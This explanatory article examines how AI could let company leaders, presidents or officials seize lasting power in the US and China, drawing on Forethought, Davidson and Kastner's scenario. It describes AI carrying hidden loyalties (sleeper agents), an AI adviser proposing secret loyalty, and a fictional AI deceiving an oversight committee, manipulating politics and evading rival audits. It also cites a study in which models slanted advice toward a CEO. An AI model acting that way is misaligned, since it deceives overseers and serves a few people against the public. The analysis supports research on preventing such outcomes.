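# How AI could concentrate power in the United States and China: which actors become most dangerous, and when

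## What it means to concentrate power with AI, and where the two countries start

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of artificial intelligence by one person or a small group to gain lasting control that no election, court, rival or uprising could end. They might seize a government by force or take it over from within over several years. Winning an election or dominating a market does not meet this definition on its own, because a president can lose the next election and a company can face a new competitor or an unfavorable court ruling.

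Most developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable AI models, are in the United States, like OpenAI and Anthropic, or in China, like DeepSeek and Alibaba. The American developers are private, and the federal government is gaining authority over them. In China, the Party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government, army and courts it directs, has supervised developers from the start. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the AI strategy research institute Forethought, argues that whoever seized power in the country with the most advanced AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world, which is another reason to watch these two countries. Researchers disagree about whom to fear most, and much of their disagreement is about how capable AI will be when someone tries to seize power.

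### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers to police the streets, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and any of these people can refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that the coalition can desert a leader who disappoints it. They take the point from *The Logic of Political Survival*, by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues.

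Soldiers matter most when power is being seized. Davidson explained why in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP episode 46), drawing on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so each hopes to be on the winning side and has to guess what the rest will do. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy some important buildings. The announcement becomes believable when nobody contradicts it. Some plotters gather the top commanders in one room and declare that everyone present has agreed, and nobody objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the majority prefers the old government, as long as the soldiers in that majority don't know that the others share their view.

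The same logic protects established democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so few would believe a plotter's announcement. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. They are more exposed to the slower executive coup, in which an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes one check after another. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a working democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Even an executive coup needs many people to cooperate, and the leader has to offer supporters a cause they can defend.

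Officials and workers matter more once the new ruler has to govern. Officials can delay an order, leak it or ignore it, and workers can strike. In Ghana, Davidson recalled, discontent across society led a military government to hand power back. Governments also depend on taxes. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours observes in *Extreme power concentration* that healthy, contented people work better and pay more, which gives even a selfish government a reason to look after them. Anyone who wants to do something very large has also had to persuade many people that it is at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run.

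AI that could do all these jobs would end the dependence. Drones and robots could replace soldiers, software could replace officials, and a general strike would have little effect if machines kept the factories open. The new ruler could then replace even the allies who had helped with the coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the result might last because a regime could save a copy of a loyal AI model and keep refilling its workforce from that copy, whereas human loyalty wavers. A plotter also wouldn't have to replace everybody. Davidson suggested that 10% of military AI systems might be enough, provided that the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

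Power could also stay dispersed. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons it might: competition might keep strong models in the public's hands, companies that fall behind might catch up, and AI might make governments more transparent. The argument about soldiers also depends on machines that can do a soldier's work, and no army has yet replaced its troops with such machines.

### Three risk factors

Forethought traces the danger to three features that AI systems, or access to them, might have.

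AI systems have a singular loyalty when their makers openly build them to obey one leader instead of the law or an institution. Suppose a government in a standoff with a rival power rushes to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they follow the commander-in-chief. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, and the robots later carry out an illegal order. No one needs to hide anything or plan brilliantly for this to happen. Davidson thinks singular loyalty could be enough by itself for a coup, because a demand for obedient military machines looks like an ordinary chain of command.

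An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve someone without its users' knowledge. A chief executive might replace the company's engineers with obedient AI and order it to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually an army could buy drones that would follow his orders. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, though Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. A plotter would also risk being exposed later, because someone who kept a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could discover the loyalty five years later with a better test.

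Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking systems to themselves, and when the legislature opposes the president, he uses them to take over the army's robots. A much milder version has already occurred. In 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release and limited it to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a program that let firms such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use the model for defense. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, approves of the precaution but objects that one private company was choosing who could defend themselves, by its own criteria. Several large firms had the model, so it was far from one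 person's private weapon, but as in the scenario, a few people decided who would get it.

These dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive whose internal systems openly obey him can order them to plant secret loyalties in the systems the company sells. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI political adviser can ask it how to get a doubtful legislature to accept obedient robots. But loyalties of either kind, open or secret, bring someone to power only after governments or armies deploy the systems, whereas exclusive access could be dangerous earlier, while the AI is still inside a developer's data centers.

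Filan objected that if AI makes a plotter stronger, other people could use their own AI to resist. When the plotter has exclusive access, their AI is worse than the plotter's. Davidson replied that even equally good AI may be of little help to them under singular loyalty, because the government controls the robots and nobody else can load different software into them.

### Means, motive and opportunity

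We can compare the people who might seize power with AI by their means, motive and opportunity. Means are the AI systems, troops or money that an attempt would take. Motive is the wish for more power, or the fear of what a rival would do with it. Opportunity means that nobody would notice in time, or that nobody who noticed could intervene. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. Senior people in the security agencies belong with the military officials, since they too may control secret and powerful tools.

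Company leaders have exclusive access by default, because their own staff build the models. They have no soldiers and no lawful claim to command any, so any loyalty they planted in military systems would have to stay secret. Davidson sees few effective checks on chief executives, and he expects them to use AI to increase their influence at the margin. On AXRP he gave the example of Elon Musk, who he said was changing the chatbot Grok's instructions to promote political views Musk likes. He was much less sure that an executive would go as far as planting a secret loyalty.

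Heads of state already command soldiers and police, and they can openly demand loyal AI as something their office requires, so there is no plot to uncover. But they must first get the AI from the companies. They must also overcome resistance from courts, legislatures and officers where these are independent. Such checks are weaker in China, and Davidson remarked that an AI-enabled coup there might only cement the existing system.

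Military and security officials work with the weapons every day and may hold clearances for the most dangerous tools. Forethought imagines an army in which most personnel rely on the same AI adviser. Some high-ranking officers, convinced that the civilian government is endangering the country, hack into the adviser and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. The adviser would serve the same purpose as the captured radio station Singh describes, and this could work before robots replace any soldiers. Officers are limited because each controls only part of the force and answers to superiors. Davidson suspects that the people who buy and set up military software may be better placed than the commanders who use it.

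Motive is the hardest of the three to judge in advance. Forethought suspects that many people would think of seizing power only if they had an easy chance, which is a reason to give means and opportunity more weight. Estimates of the probability are still too rough to help much. When Filan asked for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the figure "very made up". He put the chance that a leader would do something so extreme at about 40%, and the chance that it would then work at about 40%, which together give 16%. He also wondered whether the chances for the company route and the presidential route should be added, which would give a higher figure.

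### Four stages of AI capability

An actor's means of concentrating power change as AI improves, so actors need to be compared at specific stages of AI progress. The four stages below were devised for this reference. Based on the argument about cooperation, the last column lists the people who could still obstruct an attempt by refusing to take part.

| Stage | What AI does | Whose cooperation a plotter still needs |
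|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does much of the coding and some of the research at developers | Researchers, officials, soldiers and workers |
| 2 | Does most of the AI research at a leading developer | Officials, soldiers and workers, but few researchers |
| 3 | Surpasses human experts in cyber operations, strategy and weapons design | Officials, soldiers and workers, but few hackers, planners or weapons designers |
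| 4 | Staffs offices and armed forces, together with robots | Few people or none |

At stage 2, the researchers who might have noticed and reported a secret loyalty in an AI system are no longer doing the work. AI that improves AI could also put one developer far ahead of the others, although 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this rapid progress might soon slow and let them catch up. At stage 3, exclusive access to AI becomes a serious advantage. At stage 4, AI does the work of soldiers and officials, so who holds power depends on whom the AI is loyal to.

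December 2026 falls well into stage 1. AI writes most of the code at the leading American developers and does a growing share of their research, while people still set the direction and review the results. Chinese developers are some months behind but also in stage 1. Hacking has advanced faster than AI's other abilities. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos carried out multi-stage attacks and found and exploited software flaws on its own, and it concludes that a coup by hacking autonomous weapons now feels like a near-term threat. The hacking skill is closer, but such a coup also requires an army that relies on autonomous weapons, and widespread reliance on them doesn't come until stage 4.

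An actor's peak risk is the stage at which that actor is most likely to seize lasting power. It differs between actors and need not be the highest stage. A chief executive might be most dangerous at stage 2 or 3, if the company alone has the strongest AI and the government does not yet understand what that AI can do. A general with no AI company might not have a comparable chance until stage 4.

The handover is the point at which the state, rather than the company, has the final say over a developer's strongest models. It has happened if the government prevails when it wants to use, withhold or change a model and the company objects, regardless of ownership. A state might prevail over a public release but not over how engineers train the next model, so the handover may happen in parts. Its timing affects everyone's peak risk. If it comes before stage 3, officials may control the first AI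 that can outdo experts at hacking and strategy. If it comes later, the company's leaders will have had that AI first, for however long the stage lasts. Forecasters disagree widely about the stage's length.

### The two starting points

American developers are private companies under light federal rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *The Many Open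 Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result de facto licensing. Washington has compelled a developer at least once, in June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models. More rules may follow. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to increase its oversight after the November elections (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such disclosure would help officials see when a company reaches stage 2.

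Chinese developers are also private companies with large-scale investor funding. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with backing from Tencent (Peng, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, 2026). Chinese developers differ from American ones in how the state supervises them. That same month, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, completed a state registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Days earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, but not on foreign customers' use of Chinese models over the internet (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). At home, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, penalized apps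 in 2026 for breaking its labeling rules and in September extended its safety framework to AI agents and open-source models (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). Registration, labeling and export rules apply when a model or its output reaches people outside the company. They give the Party-state a say over release, but a handover also covers the models a developer keeps for itself.

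## The view that American company leaders are most dangerous before the state steps in

In the United States, executives of the companies that build the strongest AI have the closest access to it. On one view, this makes them the country's most dangerous actors until the government takes charge of their models. A chief executive is the first to have the means to concentrate power, few people can stop him, and he has a reason to act quickly.

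### Access, weak checks and a reason to hurry

Davidson pointed out on AXRP that a president would have to interfere substantially in the development of a company's best AI to match the company's exclusive access to it. Within the company, the chief executive may have the most access. Developers will probably limit which employees can use the most dangerous models, but Forethought warns that a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, perhaps by arguing that it makes him more productive. He could also direct more of the company's computing power to his own projects. At stage 2, the company no longer has to give its strongest models to a large human staff, so a few senior people might be the only ones still using them.

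Companies have rarely overthrown governments. Davidson's best example was the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic", and he knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its weapons on its own government. Arms manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons, and because armies buy from several manufacturers, those companies would have to conspire. Neither obstacle would exist in a country whose weapons worked without soldiers and all depended on one developer's AI.

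AI employees may be less independent than human ones, even when nobody has tampered with them. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials, asking them for investment advice on behalf of a fictional company. Each investment cost money at once and paid off later. The facts about its merits stayed the same, but two sentences varied, telling the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board of directors or an outside auditor. The model could also see that the chief executive's bonus depended on an income target, and how close the company was to reaching it. Models that reported to the chief executive shifted their advice toward what would benefit him personally, although nobody had told them to. Slanting investment advice is very different from helping with a coup, but a board would be taking a risk if it relied on such models to warn it about the chief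 executive. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems show a related bias, playing down controversies about the companies that created them.

The federal government has mostly let AI companies supervise themselves. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, and President Trump signed it too. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment puts the companies' own boards in charge of audits and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

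Chief executives can also see that their control may not last. By June 2026, calls for government control or ownership of AI were prominent enough that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a rebuttal, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman made one such call in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

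Someone who expects to lose control may sincerely believe that whoever takes over will do harm. Forethought imagines a scientist, Nathan Reeves, who runs a national AI project in 2030 and fears that Pentagon officials will weaponize his work. His AI adviser, which only he can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, promising more rational government. Reeves works for the government, so nationalizing AI developers wouldn't by itself remove this motive for seizing power.

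### Kastner's scenario

In October 2025, Alex Kastner turned these arguments into a story called *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years of AI, published it. Kastner borrows the dates, the imaginary company OpenBrain and the series of ever stronger models from *AI 2027*.

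In July 2027, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that outperform any human, and AI does most of its research. The chief executive founded the company hoping to cure cancer and perhaps make people immortal. Officials still regard AI as a fairly normal technology, but he expects the next model to alarm them. They might then nationalize the company, regulate it out of existence or use the AI for their own political ends. He wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control, so he resolves not to let the government push him aside.

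By August the White House is getting worried, and OpenBrain's chief executive feels his chance is slipping away. He orders an AI that nobody monitors to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him, without yet deciding what to do with it. The company's internal checks fail, partly because it never made security a priority. The new model seems to follow OpenBrain's official rules but serves the chief executive.

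The government steps in later that year. The president creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives. The chief executive loses his special access and now has only one vote among several. Some committee members consider taking more power for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Meanwhile, it builds its successor, which has the same hidden loyalty.

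In early 2028 the AI and the committee persuade the government to combine the country's AI computing power in a single project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. OpenBrain's model now runs in its rivals' data centers. The heads of the rival companies distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and insist on using their own AIs to examine his. Their weaker systems find nothing, and officials attribute the complaints to envy.

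By the end of the year, the AI is running robot factories, helping to design weapons and writing code for most social media sites. It quietly promotes the chief executive and hinders his opponents. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive could probably stage a military coup by now but doesn't need to. He replaces the president's advisers with his own people and rules while the president serves as a figurehead. When China proposes dividing Earth and space into spheres of influence, its diplomats negotiate with him first, and the two presidents meet afterward as a formality.

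The table sets the apparent holders of power beside the person the AI obeys, and places each step in the four stages.

| Date in the story | Who seems to be in charge | Whom the strongest AI obeys | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | OpenBrain | OpenBrain, though its chief executive has unmonitored use | 2 |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain | The chief executive, secretly | 2 |
| Late 2027 | An oversight committee under the president | The chief executive, secretly | 3 |
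| Early 2028 | The same committee, with one national project | The chief executive, secretly | 3 |
| Late 2028 | The elected government | The chief executive, secretly | 3, moving into 4 |
| After 2028 | The president and Congress, in name | The chief executive, more and more openly | 4 |

The chief executive takes the decisive step in stage 2, before most officials understand what his company has. The committee gains formal authority a few months later, at the start of stage 3, but it can't overrule him while the AI secretly works for him. Forethought similarly warns that careful tests of military AI may come too late if the AI a developer uses internally is already disloyal.

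Company leaders might also come to rule without any hidden loyalty. An 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Kastner mentions a more direct version, in which the company's rules leave it unclear whether the AI must ultimately obey the chief executive, and the employees who notice are either loyal to him or feel powerless to object.

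### What the scenario assumes, and how likely it is

Kastner assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, which researchers call solving alignment, and that nobody can confidently check afterward what an AI's goals are, either because the tests are too weak or because institutions fail to run them. Kastner also assumes that one company in one country has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power and takes it when given the chance.

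Kastner admits the first two are in tension, because people who can't tell what an AI's goals are will find it hard to be sure they have given it the right ones. He also thinks the first may well be false. If alignment proves difficult enough to require a government-led slowdown, he thinks a takeover by a chief executive is less likely, because officials would probably be watching what happens inside the companies.

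He leaves readers to judge the assumption about character. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with Davidson, says he doesn't believe anyone at the leading companies is planning such a coup today. But people in the industry have long worried about one another. Kastner cites an email, made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which Ilya Sutskever wrote that part of OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.) The recipient was afraid that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. Sutskever shared that fear, so he opposed a structure for OpenAI that would let the recipient become a dictator himself.

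Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if AI doesn't itself take over from humans, the chance of a chief executive using it to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely would have to halve these figures to get the overall chance, which would be between 1% and 10%. The guesses also cover only a single ruler, and the team would give higher figures if it included small groups.

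In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) puts the chance of the routes led by company leaders at about 8%, which is within that range. Nonplus puts the chance that any group of fewer than 25 people ends up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, and most of that involves a head of government. Both estimates assume that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Company leaders get the smaller share mainly because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. All of these numbers are largely intuition, so they are better evidence of what each forecaster considers the main obstacle than of the true odds.

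### Would a secret loyalty be a good plan?

Davidson takes the company route seriously, but he told AXRP that the technical hurdles are much higher for a company leader than for a president. A president can demand loyal AI openly, while a chief executive would have to hide the AI's loyalty to him through years of improving tests. Employees might study the model in ways he didn't expect, outsiders might probe it, or somebody might find the training records. Davidson suspected that for most of the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, a plotter would think he might get caught. Eventually AI could become capable enough to remove that worry. If Davidson is right, a cautious chief executive would wait for stage 3, whereas Kastner's chief executive acts in stage 2 because he fears the government more than discovery.

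The plotter must also worry that the AI isn't loyal to him. Filan argued that a company that has built an AI capable of hiding its loyalty from others should wonder what the AI is hiding from the company. An executive who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would still be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of handing it the world, and heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives to lose. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outsiders, and he expects that a large team of AIs could build a hidden loyalty well before a single model could deceive its makers on its own. An executive willing to sell the model widely would also have accepted some of this risk already.

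Kastner did concede that the fear of losing control of an AI might deter some people from using it to seize power. A plotter would want to spread his AI through the army faster than his competitors spread theirs, but he could not tell from the outside whether it was helping him or using him. A reader of the scenario added that training a model to deceive its overseers on one subject might make it more inclined, and better able, to deceive them on others.

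Gaining control of the military would be a separate problem for the plotter. Davidson expects hundreds of specialized AI systems, rather than one general-purpose model, to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, including drones and robots. The plotter's AI would have to help design all of these systems so that the plotter could eventually command them. Military contractors might use their own staff or other AI to review the designs, and the armed forces already look out for Chinese spies who might have influenced an AI company. Davidson thinks the task might be impossible.

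Kastner's story partly avoids this objection. The Pentagon overlooks hidden flaws in its new weapons, but the chief executive never has to exploit those flaws. In a discussion with readers, Kastner said an earlier draft had ended with a military coup. He dropped that ending because he thought an AI able to defeat the army with robots could probably find a gentler way to win.

### Could AI win power by persuasion?

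The gentler way depends on politics, and some readers doubted that it would work. One thought the AI's nudges were too slight to multiply the chief executive's odds of ruling by more than about ten, which would raise odds of 1 to 1,000 to only 1 to 100. The reader compared the AI to TikTok, which could have slanted what Americans saw a few years ago but, the reader thought, could never have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party in power. Large political shifts are hard to hide from the people they hurt. If the AI manipulated politics more forcefully, it would need a huge cover-up, and the takeover would no longer be invisible.

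Kastner replied that the AI would adapt its influence to each person, know what everyone important wanted, and coordinate what it told them all. It would also be promoting someone who was already powerful and could claim credit for the wealth and inventions that AI brought. After learning that *AI 2027* describes the later model as wildly superhuman at politics, the sceptical reader agreed that manipulation by such an AI would probably succeed. But he knew people who doubted that such skill would arrive so early or help so much. Another reader objected that research shows AI influencing large groups, not getting a particular senator or general to do a particular thing.

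The limited evidence suggests that AI will become good at persuasion before it becomes good at political strategy. On AXRP, Davidson recalled two studies in which AI came close to the most persuasive humans. In one, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Davidson expected political strategy to take longer than coding or mathematics, because developers can check a program or a proof automatically but can't easily tell whether a political plan was good. That delay would put Kastner's later chapters well into stage 3, even if the secret loyalty itself were possible in stage 2.

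### Rivals as a check

Two competing developers would make a plotter's work much harder. Davidson thinks two separate companies could provide many of the benefits of competition, because they could check each other's models for secret loyalties. An army could also buy from both, so that one company's AI controlled a robot and the other's could shut it down. A plotter would then need both systems to be disloyal and to cooperate. Filan noted that people often move between companies, which makes it harder for one company to keep a large secret or get far ahead. Kastner accepts the general point. He assumes one company has a commanding lead because companies of similar strength would find it harder to act against government and society. The chief executive in his scenario soon gets rid of his American rivals.

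Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. But even a short lead could matter if AI sped up research. Kastner's OpenBrain leads its American rivals by only three to six months. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old speed.

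Cotra thinks that if a company has a few months' lead when AI matches human researchers, there is a good chance it would soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. The police and the army might then depend on the company's AI for protection against that same AI. Or the company might keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

The number of rivals may also fall. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly, since building a model is extremely expensive but serving one more customer costs little. A leading company could buy more chips, lobby for rules that hold its rivals back, or even sabotage those rivals. The government might also merge the projects for security, as it does in Kastner's story, which would remove one of the main checks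 on the company it was trying to control.

But developers depend on other companies. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A developer that rents its computers could lose access to them if its suppliers discovered a plot in time. Google is less exposed because it owns much of the computing power it uses.

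Keeping the companies evenly matched would also make the race closer, which Cotra warns would leave less time to make AI safe, and she doubts that anyone could engineer such a balance precisely. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with an outside body checking that they comply. The first rule would weaken the companies' exclusive access to their models, and the second is meant to prevent hidden loyalties.

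### When company leaders would be most dangerous

If this view is right, the risk from company leaders peaks in stage 2 or 3, just before the handover. In stage 1, a chief executive still depends on many human researchers. After a real handover, he loses his special access and officials can inspect his work. In between, his AI is improving quickly, few people are watching, and he knows his time is limited. A chief executive who moved fast and faced weak internal checks would be most dangerous in stage 2, as in Kastner's story. One who feared discovery as much as Davidson expects would be most dangerous in stage 3.

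How dangerous company leaders become depends on how early the government acts. The AI Futures Project believes that a sufficiently concerned government could stop company insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misaligned AI. It recommends early transparency about what happens inside the companies, followed by tamper-proof oversight of all their employees. If the government announced that it would take over a company long before it could inspect the models, the plan might backfire, because the chief executive would have both a deadline and time to act.

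One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalization much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch would then have great influence over the models' goals and when companies release them. If nationalization happened before stage 2, company leaders might never have the chance to overpower the state, and the officials who replaced them would be the main danger.

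## The view that danger in the United States passes to the president and the security agencies

If federal officials gain the final say over the strongest AI, much of the opportunity to seize power passes from company leaders to the president and the heads of the military and intelligence agencies. These officials would add AI to powers that no company has, including command of the armed forces and the right to keep programs classified. People who worry about this think a president could carry out a coup more easily than a company's chief executive could. They need not think that any particular president is planning one.

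### Why a president needs no secret

Davidson argued on AXRP that a president, unlike a chief executive, could act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step. The president could say that military machines have always followed orders and that drones have never been required to check whether an order was lawful. Critics would reply that he was giving himself the means to stage a coup. But if he had loyal supporters and had already punished people who opposed him, he might get his way.

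Davidson expects the president to use as little force as possible afterward, because he benefits if people still see his rule as legitimate. He begins to ignore the limits on his office. When crowds protest, he orders drones to disperse them, which human soldiers might have refused to do. He replaces reluctant officials with AI, and anyone who openly defies him is fired or imprisoned. Each time no one manages to stop him, it becomes clearer that he is in charge.

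Today's armed forces, which are loyal to the Constitution, would make this very difficult. Davidson recalled that Trump had run into friction with them when he wanted help deterring protests. Davidson was less confident about an elected leader slowly removing checks. He called Hungary the best recent example and said that many commentators saw the same thing happening in the United States.

It is unclear whether an army of robots loyal to the president would be illegal. Filan mentioned unitary executive theory, a prominent legal doctrine that gives the president personal control of the whole executive branch. Davidson replied that the framers of the Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, so a robot army that obeyed him unconditionally would violate its spirit. But the Constitution doesn't mention robots, and Davidson wasn't confident that its text forbids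 such an army. Filan added that the Supreme Court tends to favor the text over the intent behind it. A president might not have to win this argument if the robots entered service before anyone settled it.

Exclusive access to powerful AI would help a president less directly, mainly through advice on how to get systems loyal to him into the government and army. Seizing power without that step would take something much more speculative, such as automated factories, approved as a military research project, that quickly built weapons able to defeat the regular forces. The danger from a president is therefore probably greatest at stage 4, when machines can do the work of soldiers. He could prepare to seize power much earlier, when officials decide whom those machines will obey.

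Fear of the AI might deter the president from attempting a coup, as it might deter a chief executive, but only if he knew that alignment was unsolved. If he wrongly believed the AI was loyal, he might complete the coup and later lose control of the country to the AI.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, about the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI itself. His estimate gives little guidance on how likely the presidential route is. He started from conditions he considered fairly likely, that a handful of companies would build superintelligent AI and that the government could gain a lot of control over it if it tried. He then multiplied two steps, each with a 40% chance, but both described a company executive, so the resulting 16% leaves out the president. If the presidential route were equally likely and independent of the executive route, the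 chance that at least one succeeded would be about 29%, though Davidson did not do this calculation.

### How Washington could take control by degrees

A president would first have to get suitable AI from the companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay written after the executive order of June 2026, predicts that the government will gain authority over the companies gradually, and that hard nationalization, in which the state seizes or owns a developer, will come last, if at all. Some examples in the table come from outside the essay.

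| Step | What the government gains | American examples by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on models, safety tests, incidents and large computing clusters | President Biden's 2023 reporting rules, which Trump revoked in 2025; voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Conditional permission | A say in who may use a model and when the company may release it | The June 2026 order, to the extent that companies feel obliged to take part |
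| Operational integration | Models in classified systems, and priority over other customers in a crisis | Use of Anthropic's models by the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Hard nationalization | Ownership or outright control of a developer | None |

The government has not taken these steps in order. Defense and intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, but much of the visibility that should come first still depends on voluntary disclosure.

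The Cairo Review names four triggers that could push Washington toward operational integration or beyond. First, a model might cross a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer admits it is too dangerous to release. Mythos was an early case. Second, officials might learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability. Third, the armed forces might come to depend so heavily on AI that they demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. Fourth, there might be a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

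Even then, the essay considers an outright takeover unlikely. The government would have to settle questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law, and the companies' cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products would complicate a takeover. Officials could get most of what they want by treating developers like arms manufacturers, which are privately owned but work under security clearances and give the government priority in an emergency. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn does mention "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, but the essay interprets this as contingency planning.

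The June order stopped well short of that. The White House withdrew a first version in late May and then issued a slightly modified one. Under the order, companies can choose to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release, with confidentiality rules and classified testing. But The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe officials expect early access and constant consultation around major launches, whatever the order requires. If so, the voluntary arrangement is becoming an informal review that Congress has not approved.

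The order matters for power concentration because officials can use a model early as well as examine it. A month's head start would matter far more if AI sped up research, as would a company's short lead over its rivals. Some agencies may already have closer access than the order provides. Reports from June described the NSA using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency. Spying on foreign networks is the NSA's job, and nothing suggests that anyone has used the model against domestic opponents. Still, officials who use a restricted model in secret have a form of exclusive access without owning the company.

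### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, it told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

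Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026. He told them that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave them until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions.

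Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that the decision about how the military fights belonged to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth applied the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

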